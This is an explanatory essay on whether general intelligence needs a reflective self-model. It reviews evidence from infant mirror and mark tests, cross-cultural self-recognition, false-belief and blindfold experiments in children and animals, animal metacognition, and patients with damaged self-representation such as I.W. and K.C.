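All the infants in these experiments had some information about their own bodies. *Five levels of self-awareness as they unfold early in life* (Rochat, 2003) describes a test of 24-hour-old babies. Newborns tend to turn towards something that touches their cheek, and these babies did so more often when the experimenter's finger touched the cheek than when their own hand did. A baby's own touch produces two sensations at once, one in the hand and one in the face, and this may be enough for the baby to tell the two kinds of touch apart.

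By two months, infants notice some of the effects of their actions. Philippe Rochat, a psychologist at Emory University, and Tricia Striano gave newborns and two-month-olds a pacifier that made sounds when they pressed on it. The pitch either rose and fell with the pressure or varied at random. The two-month-olds sucked differently in the two conditions, but the newborns did not.

In Bahrick and Watson (1985), five-month-olds distinguished a live video of their own moving legs from one that did not match their movements. Three-month-olds as a group did not, but individual infants tended to look much more at one screen than the other. Bahrick and Watson suggest that infants this young may be shifting their interest from themselves to other people. If so, some three-month-olds could already detect the match.

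Rochat's experiments on reaching come closest to showing a bodily self-model. Infants of four to six months were less likely to reach for a toy if they could not yet sit steadily. Among infants who sat equally well, wrist weights also reduced reaching, although the infants had no trouble moving their arms. The weights made it easier to topple forward, so the infants seem to have taken their balance into account before reaching. A simpler possibility is that they stopped because they felt unsteady as soon as they began to lean.

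Rochat also relies on reports that newborns copy an adult who sticks out her tongue. This evidence is now much weaker, because a larger study in 2016 followed infants through their first weeks and found no sign of such imitation. Evidence from touch, sucking and reaching better supports an early sense of the body.

### The rouge experiments

Beulah Amsterdam published the first mark test for children in 1972. *Just Before I Recognize Myself* describes her procedure, in which a mother put rouge on the side of her infant's nose before the infant saw a mirror. Amsterdam observed 88 children between 3 and 24 months old. From about six months, they treated the reflection as a playmate. In the second year many became wary of it, and after 20 months three quarters looked embarrassed or admired themselves. Sixty-five percent of those aged 20 to 24 months recognised themselves.

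Later in the decade, Michael Lewis and Jeanne Brooks-Gunn tested children aged 9 to 24 months. According to LibreTexts' *Development of Sense of Self*, each mother put rouge on her child's nose while pretending to wipe the child's face. None of the youngest children touched their own noses at the mirror, but about three quarters of the oldest did.

The proportion of children who recognise themselves varies between studies. *Mirror-image responses and the development of self-recognition during the first two years* (1974) reports self-recognition in 52 percent of children aged 19 to 24 months. Its 77 infants saw mirrors with four levels of distortion and responded to the distorted images much as they did to a plain one. Children of this age may therefore be responding to the general layout of a face rather than its details.

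Rochat arranged the findings on infants and older children into levels, which he illustrates by what a child would do at a mirror, and he gives an age for each level after the first. At level 0, a child does not notice that there is a mirror, like a bird that flies into the glass. At level 1, from birth, she notices that the image moves exactly when she does. At level 2, at about two months, she explores how the image relates to her body. At level 3, at about 18 months, she reaches for the mark on her own face. At level 4, at about three years, she recognises herself in old photographs and recordings. At level 5, at four or five, she also considers how she appears to other people.

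Levels 1 and 2 require at most a bodily self-model, while level 4 involves representing one's own past. The order is plausible, but the evidence for the lowest levels does not come from mirrors. Newborns are placed at level 1 because of how they respond to touch, and nobody has shown that they notice anything special about their reflections.

Self-recognition also keeps developing long after children pass the mark test. The psychologist Daniel Povinelli secretly put a large sticker on children's heads, filmed them and showed them the recording three minutes later. Three-year-olds reached for the sticker when they watched themselves live, but not when they watched the replay. One three-year-old girl named herself on the screen, then asked, "but why is she wearing my shirt?" Most children did not say "me" instead of their own name until they were about four.

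### What arrives with mirror recognition

In the introduction to their study of zoo apes, *Comparing the Performances of Chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) and Gorillas (Gorilla gorilla gorilla)*, Vanhooland, Mager and colleagues (2025) list pretend play, personal pronouns, embarrassment and concern for people in distress among the abilities that develop alongside self-recognition in children. This fits Gallup's view that self-knowledge leads to an understanding of others.

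The timing fits another explanation equally well. A boy who holds a banana to his ear and talks into it has to keep in mind both the real banana and the pretend telephone. A child at the mirror likewise has to see an image and take it to stand for her own body. Some psychologists think that pretend play and self-recognition both depend on secondary representation, the ability to hold in mind a second version of something alongside what one currently perceives. On this account, both result from a more general change in how children represent things, rather than self-recognition producing pretend play. Rochat, too, connects passing the mark test with the growth of symbols and language.

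If a new self-model drove the other changes, they should follow it closely in each child. Edison, in a master's thesis at Memorial University of Newfoundland, gave 90 children aged 15 to 23 months a rouge test and also tested whether they used their own names or pronouns, recognised their photographs and could find an object they had seen in a mirror. Another ten children did the same tasks every two weeks. Children recognised themselves in the mirror first, then used pronouns, then recognised their photographs, but Edison concludes that the abilities develop independently. This counts against the idea that one new representation sets off all the rest, although a self-model could still be one of several things each ability needs.

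Pronouns in particular take children a long time to learn. *A Study of the early use of self words by a child*, by the sociologist Charles Horton Cooley, records how one of his children learned them. Most of the observations begin in the child's twentieth month, and the child used such words normally only by the thirty-third. The year this took suggests that "I" requires more than a self-model. The child also has to work out that the word refers to whoever says it.

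An experiment could separate these explanations by helping children recognise themselves earlier and checking whether the other abilities also come early. UT Austin's *First Recognition of Self in the Mirror Is Spurred by Touch* describes a study that used small vibrating discs to prompt toddlers to touch their own faces, both with and without a mirror. The toddlers who touched their faces more often came to recognise themselves about two months earlier than is typical. If they had also begun to pretend or to comfort others two months early, the self-model would look like a cause of those abilities. The result does suggest that learning to match the touches they feel with the touches they see helps children recognise themselves, so a better bodily self-model may lead to self-recognition.

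### Children who do not touch the mark

Studies have found large differences between societies in when children pass the mirror test, although psychologists long assumed that children everywhere recognise themselves at about the same age. In line with that assumption, Beatrice Priel and Scania de Schonen reported in 1986 that infants from a Bedouin tribe who had never used mirrors passed as early as Israeli infants who had. In the most extreme later result, Tanya Broesch, Rochat and colleagues tested 82 Kenyan children aged 18 to 72 months in 2010, and only two passed.

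Broesch and colleagues suggested that children who learn to comply with adults may leave a mark alone because they assume the experimenter meant it to be there, and did not conclude that Kenyan five-year-olds lack a self-model. HuffPost reports Rochat's related idea that the test measures whether a child cares how she looks to others. The psychologist Heidi Keller and colleagues see the varying results more as real differences in how children develop. They found that infants in Germany, Greece and Costa Rica were more likely to pass at 18 to 20 months than Nso infants in Cameroon, and argue that some styles of parenting lead children to think of themselves as separate individuals earlier.

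Ross, Yilmaz and colleagues, in *Cultural differences in self-recognition*, paired the mirror test with a task in which the child's appearance does not matter. They studied 33 infants in rural Zambia, 31 in Dundee and 22 in Istanbul, all aged 15 to 18 months. Each infant stood on a mat tied to a toy shopping trolley, and a researcher encouraged the child to push it to their mother. The trolley would not move properly until the child stepped off the mat. Scottish infants passed the mirror test more often than Zambian infants, but Zambian infants did better with the trolley. Turkish infants matched the Scots on the mirror test and the Zambians with the trolley.

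The Zambian result is less secure than it looks. Nine Zambian infants dropped out of the comparison because they would not go near the trolley, compared with one infant in each of the other groups. If those nine were also the least likely to solve the problem, leaving them out raised the Zambian pass rate. The coders also agreed only moderately at first about which infants had passed, because some infants slid a foot off the mat by accident.

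Even so, the study makes it hard to treat passing either test as the start of a self-model. Across 74 infants, passing the mirror test was unrelated to passing the trolley test. An earlier trolley study by Chris Moore and colleagues had found a moderate correlation, and Vanhooland and colleagues found none in chimpanzees and gorillas. A child may therefore learn that her weight holds down a mat without recognising her face, or the other way round.

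Infants use information about their bodies to guide their movements many months before they can use it to solve a puzzle. Six-month-olds seem to allow for their own balance when they reach. But in Moore's trolley study, 21-month-olds were better than 15-month-olds at stepping off the mat, though no better at dealing with a heavy object placed on it. Children can therefore reason about an object as an obstacle at a younger age than they can reason about their own bodies as one.

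Petrović, Schäfer and colleagues (2026), in *Mirror Self-Recognition in ni-Vanuatu Toddlers*, changed the procedure instead. They tested 56 children aged 17 to 36 months in a farming community in Vanuatu. They added a mark on the leg as a control, measured how much each child engaged with the mirror, and noted whether children groomed themselves or looked embarrassed in front of it. Of the whole group, 29 percent passed, none of them younger than 24 months, but most children passed by the end of their third year. Those who passed also tended to deal with the leg mark and to groom themselves or look embarrassed.

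Earlier research in similar communities had mostly stopped at 24 months, so it would have counted these children as failing the mirror test when they only passed it later. Their results do not explain the behaviour of the older Kenyan children, which probably had more to do with the situation than with what they knew about themselves. A child's experience with other people also matters. In both Vanuatu and Canada, infants whose mothers copied them more during play did better on the mirror test.

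### Infants as general learners

An 18-month-old who does not yet touch a mark on her own face when she sees it in a mirror can already walk, understands many words, knows that hidden toys still exist and can find new ways to reach them. She has learned much of what she knows, and her learning is already broad, covering syllables, cloths and faces.

An infant who does not yet recognise herself does much worse on harder problems, and cannot plan tomorrow's walk, follow a recipe or explain why a tower fell. In the terms of Hernández-Orallo and colleagues, she may be fairly general while having little capability. However, nobody has measured infants in this way, and someone who thinks general intelligence requires a self-model can reply that infants only have the capacity to become generally intelligent. The abilities that make adults versatile, such as fluent language and planning, develop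 mainly between two and five, when children also develop the use of pronouns, autobiographical memory and the ability to recognise themselves in old recordings.

Because of that overlap, the evidence from children cannot refute the strong form of the view. It does count against a developmental version in which a child must represent herself reflectively before she can begin to learn broadly. Three-month-olds who have learned to move a mobile by kicking remember it for about a week, although adults remember almost nothing from that age. HuffPost mentions the proposal that early memories fade because the child has no self-concept yet to attach them to. If that is right, the missing self-concept affects which events become part of a life story, but does not stop an infant from learning from them.

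The minimal view fits the evidence better, but partly because nothing in a normal childhood could contradict it. Infants can feel their own bodies from birth, and the first skills they learn, such as reaching, depend on this. Researchers cannot raise a child without a body to see whether she would still learn language and cause and effect. The ages at which children pass the mark test are an upper limit on when self-recognition begins, since a child may recognise her face for weeks before she bothers to touch a spot of rouge on it.

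## Whether knowing other minds, or one's own uncertainty, depends on a self-model

By the age of four or five, most children can tell stories about their own past and understand that other people can be wrong about where things are. Gallup thought that people use knowledge of their own minds to understand other minds. If he was right, and if general intelligence includes dealing with other people, then general intelligence needs a reflective self-model. Metacognition is the basis for a similar argument, since a problem-solver who cannot tell when she is guessing will waste effort and make avoidable mistakes. Both arguments fail if people and animals can understand other minds and recognize their own uncertainty without a self-model, and both are weaker if general intelligence is possible without these abilities.

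### Four accounts of how people understand minds

Psychologists often test whether children understand belief by telling them a story. *Empirical challenges from the comparative and developmental literature to the Shared Intentionality Theory* describes a version in which a doll called Sally puts a marble in her basket and goes for a walk. While she is away, another doll, Anne, moves the marble to her own box. A child who says that Sally will look in the basket understands that Sally acts on what she believes, even when it is false.

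According to simulation theory, which the philosopher Alvin Goldman defends, the child imagines herself in Sally's place, having left the marble in the basket. She uses her own mind to work out what she would do, and expects Sally to do the same. To use the result, she has to recognise what she would think and want, so knowledge of her own mind should come first.

The psychologist Alison Gopnik defends the "theory theory", the view that children develop concepts such as belief and desire much as scientists develop a theory, because the concepts explain what people do. Children apply the same concepts to themselves and to other people, so they should come to understand their own beliefs and other people's at about the same time.

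The philosopher Peter Carruthers thinks that mindreading, the ability to work out what someone thinks, evolved for dealing with other people, and that people learn about their own beliefs and decisions by turning it on themselves. On his view, people have direct access to what they see, feel and silently say to themselves, but they must interpret this evidence to find out what they think. If he is right, nobody could know their own beliefs without being able to read minds.

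An experiment that Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson reported in 1977 fits this account. They asked shoppers to pick the best of four pairs of stockings, which were identical. Forty percent chose the pair on the far right and only 12 percent the pair on the far left. The shoppers said they had chosen for quality, and almost all denied that position could have mattered. They seem to have explained their choice as an onlooker would. But someone who believes in introspection can reply that the shoppers knew which pair they preferred and were wrong only about why.

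The psychologist Cecilia Heyes compares mindreading to reading print. She argues that children learn it from adults, who talk to them about what people think and want, and that genes supply only general abilities such as attention and memory. On her account, the order of learning depends partly on what adults teach.

| Account | How a person understands others | What should come first | Does it need a reflective self-model? |
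|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | By imagining being them | Knowledge of one's own mind | Yes, in Goldman's version |
| Theory | By applying concepts that explain behaviour | Neither | No, although the same concepts produce one |
| Carruthers | With an ability that evolved for reading others | Mindreading | No; self-knowledge depends on mindreading |
| Heyes | With skills learned from other people | Whatever adults teach | Not necessarily |

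### What children say about their own mistakes

One way to compare these accounts is to ask children about their own past beliefs. An experimenter shows a child a sweet box and asks what is in it. The child says sweets, opens it and finds pencils. The experimenter then asks what the child thought was in the box before opening it, and what a friend who has not looked inside will think. Many three-year-olds answer "pencils" to both questions, misreporting a belief they stated aloud a minute earlier.

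In 2001 Henry Wellman, David Cross and Julian Watson combined the results of 178 studies of false belief. Children did about equally well on questions about their own false beliefs and other people's. In *Three Levels of Consciousness*, Wechsler (2019) cites their analysis as evidence that children typically pass the standard spoken tests from the age of four. Wechsler adds that at this age they can also apply theory of mind to their own mental states.

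Gopnik would expect equal performance, and it is also compatible with Carruthers's account, on which people use one ability to know their own minds and those of others. It is a smaller problem for simulation theory than it seems. A child who remembers believing that the box held sweets has to set aside what she now knows, just as she does when she imagines her friend's belief. Both questions may be hard for that reason, even if she knows her current beliefs directly.

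Some of the best evidence for Heyes's view comes from a new sign language in Nicaragua. Deaf children began to create it after new schools brought them together in the late 1970s. Jennie Pyers and Ann Senghas reported in 2009 that adults who had learned its earliest form, which had few signs for thinking and knowing, did worse on a picture-based false-belief test than younger signers who had learned a richer form. Two years later the older signers used more of these signs and did better on the test. They were already adults before they improved, so they must have learned a great deal about the world while still having trouble with false beliefs.

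### Blindfolds that block the view and blindfolds that don't

Infants and animals cannot take spoken tests, and their behaviour in nonverbal tests is hard to interpret. An infant who expects Sally to look in the basket may have learned only that people look for things where they last saw them. To get around this problem, Heyes proposed in 1998 that an animal wear two pairs of goggles of different colours, one see-through and one opaque, and then watch others wear them. The animal would have to draw on its own experience to tell who could see, because the two pairs would not look see-through or opaque from the outside.

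Meltzoff and Brooks (2008), in *Self-Experience as a Mechanism for Learning About Others*, tried a version with 96 one-year-olds. An experimenter played with 64 of them for about seven minutes each, holding a black cloth between the infant's eyes and a toy. The cloth was opaque for 32 of these infants and had a window cut in it for the other 32. The remaining 32 infants only handled the cloth on a table, for about three minutes. The experimenter then put on an opaque blindfold and turned her head towards one of two objects, four times. An infant scored +1 for looking first at the object the experimenter faced, −1 for looking at the other and 0 for looking at neither.

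One-year-olds ordinarily follow the "gaze" of a blindfolded adult as if she could see. Infants who had found that the blindfold cloth blocked their own view did so much less. Their gaze-following scores averaged 0.12, compared with 0.56 for infants who had only handled the cloth and 0.69 for those who had played with a cloth that had a window in it.

By 18 months, infants have usually stopped following the head turns of a blindfolded adult. Meltzoff and Brooks therefore gave a third of 72 infants this age a trick cloth that looked opaque but was see-through up close. These infants then followed the blindfolded experimenter's head turns more, with an average score of 1.04, compared with 0.12 for infants who had played with an opaque cloth and 0.33 for those who had only handled one. The infants given the trick cloth learned something from it that they could hardly have learned at home.

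So infants use what they have learned about their own view to predict what someone else will do, at an age when few or none pass the mark test. How much of a self-model this takes depends on what they learned. An infant may think, in effect, "I couldn't see, so she can't", or she may have learned that the cloth stops whoever is behind it from seeing things. Meltzoff and Brooks favour a version of the second reading, in which infants learn how viewer, barrier and object must be positioned for the viewer to see the object. An infant who has learned this does not need to represent her own experience as hers.

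Meltzoff and Brooks also doubt that first-person experience is the only way to understand other minds. They suggest that infants could learn about a blindfold by watching whether its wearer fumbles for things. Research on reaching gives this idea some support. Three-month-olds who had picked up toys while wearing sticky mittens seemed to understand better what a reaching adult was trying to get. Other researchers then got much the same effect by showing infants a sticky rod that lifted toys, without the infants doing anything themselves.

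Kano, Krupenye and colleagues, in *Great apes use self-experience to anticipate an agent's action in a false-belief test*, extended the method from testing understanding of gaze to testing understanding of belief. They built on a 2011 experiment in which 36 infants aged 18 months first tried either an opaque blindfold or a trick one they could see through. The infants then watched a film in which a puppet put a toy in a box, a woman put on a blindfold, and the puppet took the toy away. When she took the blindfold off, 14 of the 18 infants who had tried the opaque blindfold looked first towards the place where she had last seen the toy, compared with 6 of the 18 who had tried the trick one.

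Kano and colleagues gave 47 chimpanzees, bonobos and orangutans a few minutes with a cloth screen that was either opaque or see-through at close range. The apes then watched a film in which an ape-like character hid an object in one of two boxes while a man looked on. The man went behind the screen, and the character moved the object to the other box, then left with it. When the man came back, he reached towards the middle of the two boxes for six seconds.

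Only 30 of the apes looked at either box during those seconds. The 13 that knew the screen was opaque looked longer at the box where the man had last seen the object than at the other. The remaining 17 showed no preference, a significant difference between the groups (P = 0.033). The groups did not differ in where they looked first. Heyes had suggested that infants familiar with a see-through blindfold might find it less distracting and so notice more of what the puppet did. Kano and colleagues checked for this in the apes and found that both groups had paid equal attention to the object's movements.

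The apes could still have reasoned about lines of sight rather than experiences, as Kano and colleagues acknowledge. Apes may also track where someone last encountered an object without a concept of belief. The psychologist Ian Apperly and the philosopher Stephen Butterfill call this a minimal theory of mind. It would let an animal predict where a person will search, but not that the person will mistake one object for another.

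Animals do not always use their own experience with a barrier to work out what others can see. Lonardo, Putnik and colleagues (2024), in *Dogs do not use their own experience with novel barriers to infer others' visual access*, tested 92 pet dogs in two experiments with a pair of tunnels, one with a transparent screen inside and one with an opaque screen. The dogs learned which was which, and when they wanted to watch a person hidden behind the tunnels, most went first to the one they could see through. But they were no more likely to follow her gaze when she looked through the transparent screen than through the opaque one, and they did not prefer to steal a treat where the opaque screen blocked her view. Dogs respond well to whether a person's eyes are open or her back is turned, so they handle many social situations by reading behaviour.

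Chimpanzees have had mixed results on similar tests. Lonardo and colleagues describe one project in which the kind of mask an experimenter wore did not affect whether chimpanzees followed her gaze, but they did prefer to steal food from under a lid they knew was opaque from her side.

### Ravens at the peephole

Ravens hide food and steal from one another, so a raven has good reason to care whether another can see it. In *Ravens attribute visual access to unseen competitors*, Bugnyar, Reber and Buckner (2016) studied whether ravens take this into account when they cannot see the competitor. They used two rooms separated by windows that could be opened or shut. When the windows were open and another raven was watching, birds hid their food quickly and seldom went back to improve the hiding place. When the windows were shut and they could only hear the other raven, they took longer and went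 back more often.

The researchers then opened a small peephole in one of the covers. Each raven watched through it while a person on the other side buried a piece of cheese, and was then let in to find it. Nine of the ten ravens learned to do this, and one was too scared of the holes. In the test, the researchers shut the windows, left one peephole open, and played raven sounds from a loudspeaker in the empty room. All nine birds had looked through the hole to steal cheese, but none had ever seen a raven use it to watch them.

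Ravens finished hiding their food faster when a peephole was open than when it was closed (P = 0.012) and returned less often to improve the hiding place (P = 0.024), as if someone might be watching. *An avian perspective on simulating other minds* presents the experiment as a test of whether birds use their own experience to work out another's point of view. An earlier finding points the same way: scrub jays that had been seen hiding food moved it later only if they had themselves stolen food from other jays.

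Ravens did less well at judging exactly what a thief could see. A raven could have hidden its food along the part of the wall that a thief couldn't see through the open peephole. On average, the ravens put 2.78 items out of view and 1.78 in view, a difference that could easily be due to chance. They may have learned that an open peephole means someone can watch, without imagining the view from the other side.

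If ravens attribute sight to others, that is a problem for Gallup's prediction, since they did not go for a hidden mark in the mirror test. Either the ability does not depend on recognising oneself in a mirror, or the mirror test missed something in ravens. The problem is smaller for Kohda and colleagues, who tie theory of mind to private self-awareness, which ravens might have in some form that a mirror does not reveal.

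### False belief in infants after the replications

If infants understood false beliefs before they recognised themselves, that would be strong evidence against Gallup's view. In 2005 Kristine Onishi and Renée Baillargeon reported signs of such an understanding at 15 months, when few Western children pass the mark test. In 2007 Victoria Southgate and colleagues reported that two-year-olds looked ahead to where a woman with a false belief would search. Many researchers took findings like these as evidence that theory of mind begins in infancy.

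Kulke (2018) points out that the positive results from tests of where people look in anticipation came from few laboratories, often with fewer than ten people in each condition. Studies with larger samples have given weaker support. A group including the psychologist Josef Perner could not repeat the 2007 finding with 48 two- and three-year-olds. In *A two-lab direct replication attempt of Southgate, Senju, & Csibra (2007)*, Hernik, Kampis and colleagues (2022) showed the original films to 160 children of about two. Although two of the original researchers took part, the team concluded that the method does not reliably get two-year-olds to predict what the woman will do, so it cannot show whether they understand her belief. Kaltefleiter (2022) repeated a related test, on which three- and four-year-olds had earlier seemed to allow for a false belief. The study tested the same 185 children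 at two, three and four years old and did not reproduce the earlier result at any age.

Some of the children who failed may simply have looked at the box where the toy had last been. In one version of the film, the woman sees the toy move to the second box before she turns away, and the puppet then removes it. In the other version, she turns away before the toy moves to the second box. Kano and colleagues report that in some replications, children did better than chance on the first version and worse than chance on the other, as they would if they looked at the toy's last location. The apes passed the harder version, which this habit cannot explain. It also cannot easily explain the blindfold experiment with 18-month-olds, since both groups watched the same film, but that experiment had only 18 infants in each group.

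The largest test so far is *Action anticipation based on an agent's epistemic state in toddlers and adults* (Schuwerk, Kampis and colleagues, 2025), a preprint from many laboratories. It tested whether people look ahead differently depending on whether someone knows where an object is, which is an easier task than tracking a false belief. The 703 adults did. The 521 toddlers, aged 18 to 27 months, did not show the predicted difference, although toddlers in pilot studies had looked ahead to where a person's goal would take her. The toddlers may have understood the difference between knowing and not knowing without showing it in their eye movements.

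These failures do not show that infants have no theory of mind, but they remove much of the reason to think that children understand belief before they can recognize themselves. There is stronger evidence that children understand belief by age four, and by then they have much of a reflective self-model. The order in which these abilities develop is therefore no longer clear evidence against Gallup. Better evidence against him is that children find their own false beliefs as hard to understand as other people's.

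### Declining a question

Metacognition seems more directly tied to a self-model, because an animal that knows it is unsure seems to know something about itself. Researchers usually test for it by letting an animal decline a question. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer earns nothing and declining earns 0.5. Half the trials are easy and half are hard, and the animal is right on 95 percent of the easy ones and 30 percent of the hard ones.

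Suppose easy and hard trials are equally common, and an animal averages 0.95 points when it answers an easy trial, 0.30 when it answers a hard one, and 0.50 when it declines. If it always answers, it averages (0.95 + 0.30) / 2 = 0.625 points per trial. If it answers the easy trials and declines the hard ones, it averages (0.95 + 0.50) / 2 = 0.725. An animal that declines mostly on hard trials therefore seems to sense when it does not know.

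But the animal may have learned only that answering is seldom rewarded when the picture is, say, dim. Answering on a dim picture has earned it 0.30 on average and declining 0.50, so ordinary learning from reward will lead it to decline whenever the picture is dim. That rule also earns 0.725, and the animal follows it without using any information about its own mind.

To see what real self-monitoring would add, suppose that each trial has four possible answers, so that guessing is right a quarter of the time. If an animal knows the answer on a share k of trials and guesses on the rest, its accuracy is

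k + 0.25(1 − k)

An accuracy of 0.95 means that it knows the answer on about 93 percent of easy trials, and an accuracy of 0.30 means that it knows the answer on about 7 percent of hard ones. A perfect self-monitor would answer on those trials and decline the rest.

| Strategy | Points on easy trials | Points on hard trials | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answer | 0.95 | 0.30 | 0.625 |
| Always decline | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
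| Decline if the picture is dim | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.725 |
| Decline if it does not know | 0.97 | 0.53 | 0.75 |

The last two strategies earn almost the same score, but experimenters can tell them apart by accuracy if they force the animal to answer on some trials. An animal that follows the rule about dim pictures will be right on 95 percent of bright ones whether it chose to answer or had to, while a self-monitor will be more accurate on the bright pictures it chose to answer than on those it had to.

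### Monkeys, rats and ravens that may know what they know

In 2001 Robert Hampton compared how two rhesus monkeys did on memory tests they chose to take and tests they had to take. A monkey saw a picture on a screen and, after a delay, had to pick it out of four. On two thirds of the trials, it could first choose between taking the test and getting a certain but less attractive reward. On the others it had to take the test. Both monkeys were more accurate on tests they had chosen. They also mostly declined the test on occasional trials when Hampton had shown no picture at the start.

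The monkeys had to decide before the four pictures appeared, so they could not have been reacting to how hard the test looked. That left something about the state of their memory as the basis for their decision.

Allison Foote and Jonathon Crystal reported in 2007 that rats could do something similar. The rats judged whether a noise was short or long. They got six pellets for a right answer, none for a wrong one and three for declining to answer, the same proportions as in the example above. They declined most often when the noise was of middling length, and they judged difficult noises less accurately when they had to answer than when they chose to.

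This is weaker evidence than Hampton's. A noise of a given length will seem longer to a rat on some trials than on others. If the rat declines the test whenever the noise seems middling in length, it will skip many of the trials it would have got wrong and do better on the ones it answers. Simulations with no self-monitoring produced both of the rats' results. In 2017 Victoria Templer and colleagues adapted Hampton's method to rats, which had to remember the smell of scented sand and decide before the test whether to take it. These rats were also more accurate on tests they had chosen to take.

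Carruthers objects that Hampton's monkeys need not think about their own minds. A monkey with a faint memory of the picture expects little from the test and takes the certain reward. On this view, it has a weak belief about the picture but no belief about that belief. The reply is that using a signal of memory strength to decide what to do next is already a way of monitoring and controlling thinking, and so counts as metacognition. Both descriptions may fit the same brain. A phone that dims its screen when its battery runs low also monitors its own state, without representing that state as its own. Hampton's result is therefore poor evidence for a reflective self-model, though it is good evidence for metacognition.

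Another method lets the animal look before it chooses. Apes and macaques that have not seen which tube an experimenter put the food in are more likely to peer into the tubes first. Sceptics explain this by response competition, in which an animal drawn equally to several tubes hesitates and looks around, or by a general habit of searching when food is missing. In *Investigating information seeking in ravens (Corvus corax)*, the birds looked into the tubes even when they had watched the food go in. This counts against both explanations, which predict that a bird will choose at once if it has seen the food. It is also poor evidence that the ravens sensed their own ignorance, since they checked when they had no need to.

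If Hampton's monkeys do monitor their memories, Carruthers has to say either that monkeys can read minds or that they monitor their memories without self-knowledge, and he chooses the second. On that view, any richer self-model would come with mindreading, and animals could have the useful part of metacognition without such a model.

### Metacognition and intelligence in people

In people, metacognition correlates moderately with intelligence. In 2018 Kazuhiro Ohtani and Tetsuya Hisasaka combined 118 articles and found an average correlation of about 0.33 between measures of the two, which means they share about 11 percent of their variance. Metacognition still weakly predicted school performance after they controlled for intelligence.

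Marcel Veenman and colleagues estimated in 2006 that, among students of various ages, intelligence alone accounted for about 10 percent of the differences in learning, metacognitive skill alone for 17 percent, and the overlap between the two for another 20 percent. The metacognitive skills they measured include planning and checking one's work, which intelligent students might learn more easily, so the correlation does not show that metacognition makes people intelligent.

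In 2000, William Kelemen and colleagues tested how well students could predict their own memory on several tasks. Students who predicted accurately on one task did not reliably do so on another, although their memory and confidence were fairly consistent across tasks. If there is no single ability to judge oneself accurately, such an ability cannot be what unifies general intelligence.

### What a general problem-solver would lose

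A mind without theory of mind would do badly at bargaining, but it might still learn a great deal from other people, since one-year-olds follow an adult's head towards interesting things even when the adult is blindfolded. The older Nicaraguan signers suggest that people can become competent adults with a weak grasp of false belief. Still, the breadth of human abilities owes much to culture, and a species that could not tell what its teachers meant would probably never have built a culture like ours. This is a reason to think theory of mind mattered in human history, but it is weak evidence about whether an individual needs a reflective self-model to have theory of mind.

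The case for metacognition is strongest with unfamiliar problems. In the example above, an animal that had never seen the pictures would have no rule about dim ones. It would earn 0.625 by answering everything, while a self-monitor would earn 0.75 from the first trial. After enough trials, the first animal would learn the rule and earn 0.725, nearly as much as the self-monitor. This fits the economy argument, since a signal of uncertainty is most useful to a generally intelligent system, which has to handle unfamiliar problems. But such a system could get by on trial and error where mistakes do little harm, and the signal need not represent the uncertainty as the system's own.

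## Adults whose self-representation is damaged or suspended

An adult who stayed broadly intelligent after losing a reflective self-model would refute the strong form of the necessity view. Neurologists have described many people who lost part of their self-representation to infection, injury or dementia, and a few drugs and mental states seem to suspend it temporarily. Most of the patients in this section kept a normal IQ. How much this proves depends on which part of the self-model they lost, and on whether an IQ test can detect the loss.

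### Moving without feeling one's limbs

At 19, a man whom researchers call I.W. caught a virus that left him with no sense of touch below the neck and unable to tell where his limbs were without looking. He could still feel pain and temperature, and the nerves that drive his muscles worked normally. *Motor output variability, deafferentation, and putative deficits in kinesthetic reafference* reports that at first he could not make any controlled movement. Over several years he taught himself to move again by watching his limbs and imagining where they should be. He has to think about every action, even sitting, and a head cold can force him to bed because he cannot concentrate well enough to move.

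A woman known as G.L. lost the same nerve fibres at 31 and, according to *Proprioceptive loss and the perception, control and learning of arm movements*, never walked unaided again. *Vestibular signal processing in a subject with somatosensory deafferentation* describes a woman with a matching history who cannot stand but can reach, grasp and judge weights accurately while she can see what she is doing.

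These patients lost the signals that normally keep a bodily self-model up to date, but not the model itself. I.W. now updates his by sight and conscious effort, whereas other people's forward models do this without their noticing. His case gives the minimal view some support, because he could do very little until he found another way to keep track of his body. But he could think well enough to work out a method of recovery while he could barely move. A defender of the minimal view can reply that I.W. had 19 years of experience with his body and could still see it.

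### A stranger in the mirror

People with mirrored-self misidentification believe that their reflection is somebody else. The delusion affects roughly 2 to 10 percent of people with Alzheimer's disease. In 2001 Nora Breen and colleagues described two men who developed it in early dementia. One, T.H., no longer understood mirrors. When a researcher held an object behind him so that he could see it in the glass, he reached into the mirror for it. He still had normal intelligence and vocabulary, though his visual memory was poor. The other, F.E., had trouble processing faces, so the man in the mirror did not match his memory of himself.

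The delusion involves more than a missing self-image, since many people have trouble with faces or mirrors without concluding that a stranger is looking at them. Max Coltheart, one of Breen's colleagues, thinks these patients have also lost some of their ability to reject implausible beliefs, probably because of damage to the right frontal lobe.

Prosopagnosia, an inability to recognise faces, is a cleaner case. Some people with severe prosopagnosia cannot pick out their own face in a photograph, but they know that their reflection is their own because they understand mirrors. Many have normal intelligence, so an adult can do well on intelligence tests without a usable memory of her own face. This supports the dispensability view for that grade of self-model and fits the ravens' results. It does not count against the strong necessity view, because these people know a great deal about their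 own minds and histories.

### Lives without remembered events

In 1981 a motorcycle accident destroyed nearly all of the hippocampus, a structure essential for memory, on both sides of K.C.'s brain. Afterwards he could not recall a single event from his own life. He still knew facts about himself, such as which schools he had attended, and he could play chess. *Memory as Social Glue* describes his intellect, language, working memory and executive function (the ability to plan and control one's thinking) as intact. But when Endel Tulving, the psychologist who first studied him, asked about the future, K.C. could not imagine it. *Eliminating episodic memory?* reports that later studies found the same difficulty in other people with damage to the hippocampus.

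K.C.'s case is a useful test of Gallup's idea that people understand others by drawing on their own experience. In 2007 Shayna Rosenbaum and colleagues gave him and another patient with similar memory loss a set of theory-of-mind tests, and both did about as well as healthy people. K.C. also made normal choices between a small sum of money now and a larger one later, although he could not picture himself spending it. Remembering one's past therefore does not seem necessary for understanding other minds or for taking the future into account.

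K.C. kept part of his reflective self-model, however. The accident turned him from a thrill-seeking extrovert into a quiet, reserved man, and he described his new personality much as his mother did, although he remembered nothing he had done since the accident. Rosenbaum told New Hampshire Public Radio (2014) that patients like him use the facts they know about themselves to compensate for what they cannot recall. K.C. depended on other people's help for the rest of his life, but this does not clearly support the necessity view, because the same injury stopped him from remembering new events, which would make anyone dependent.

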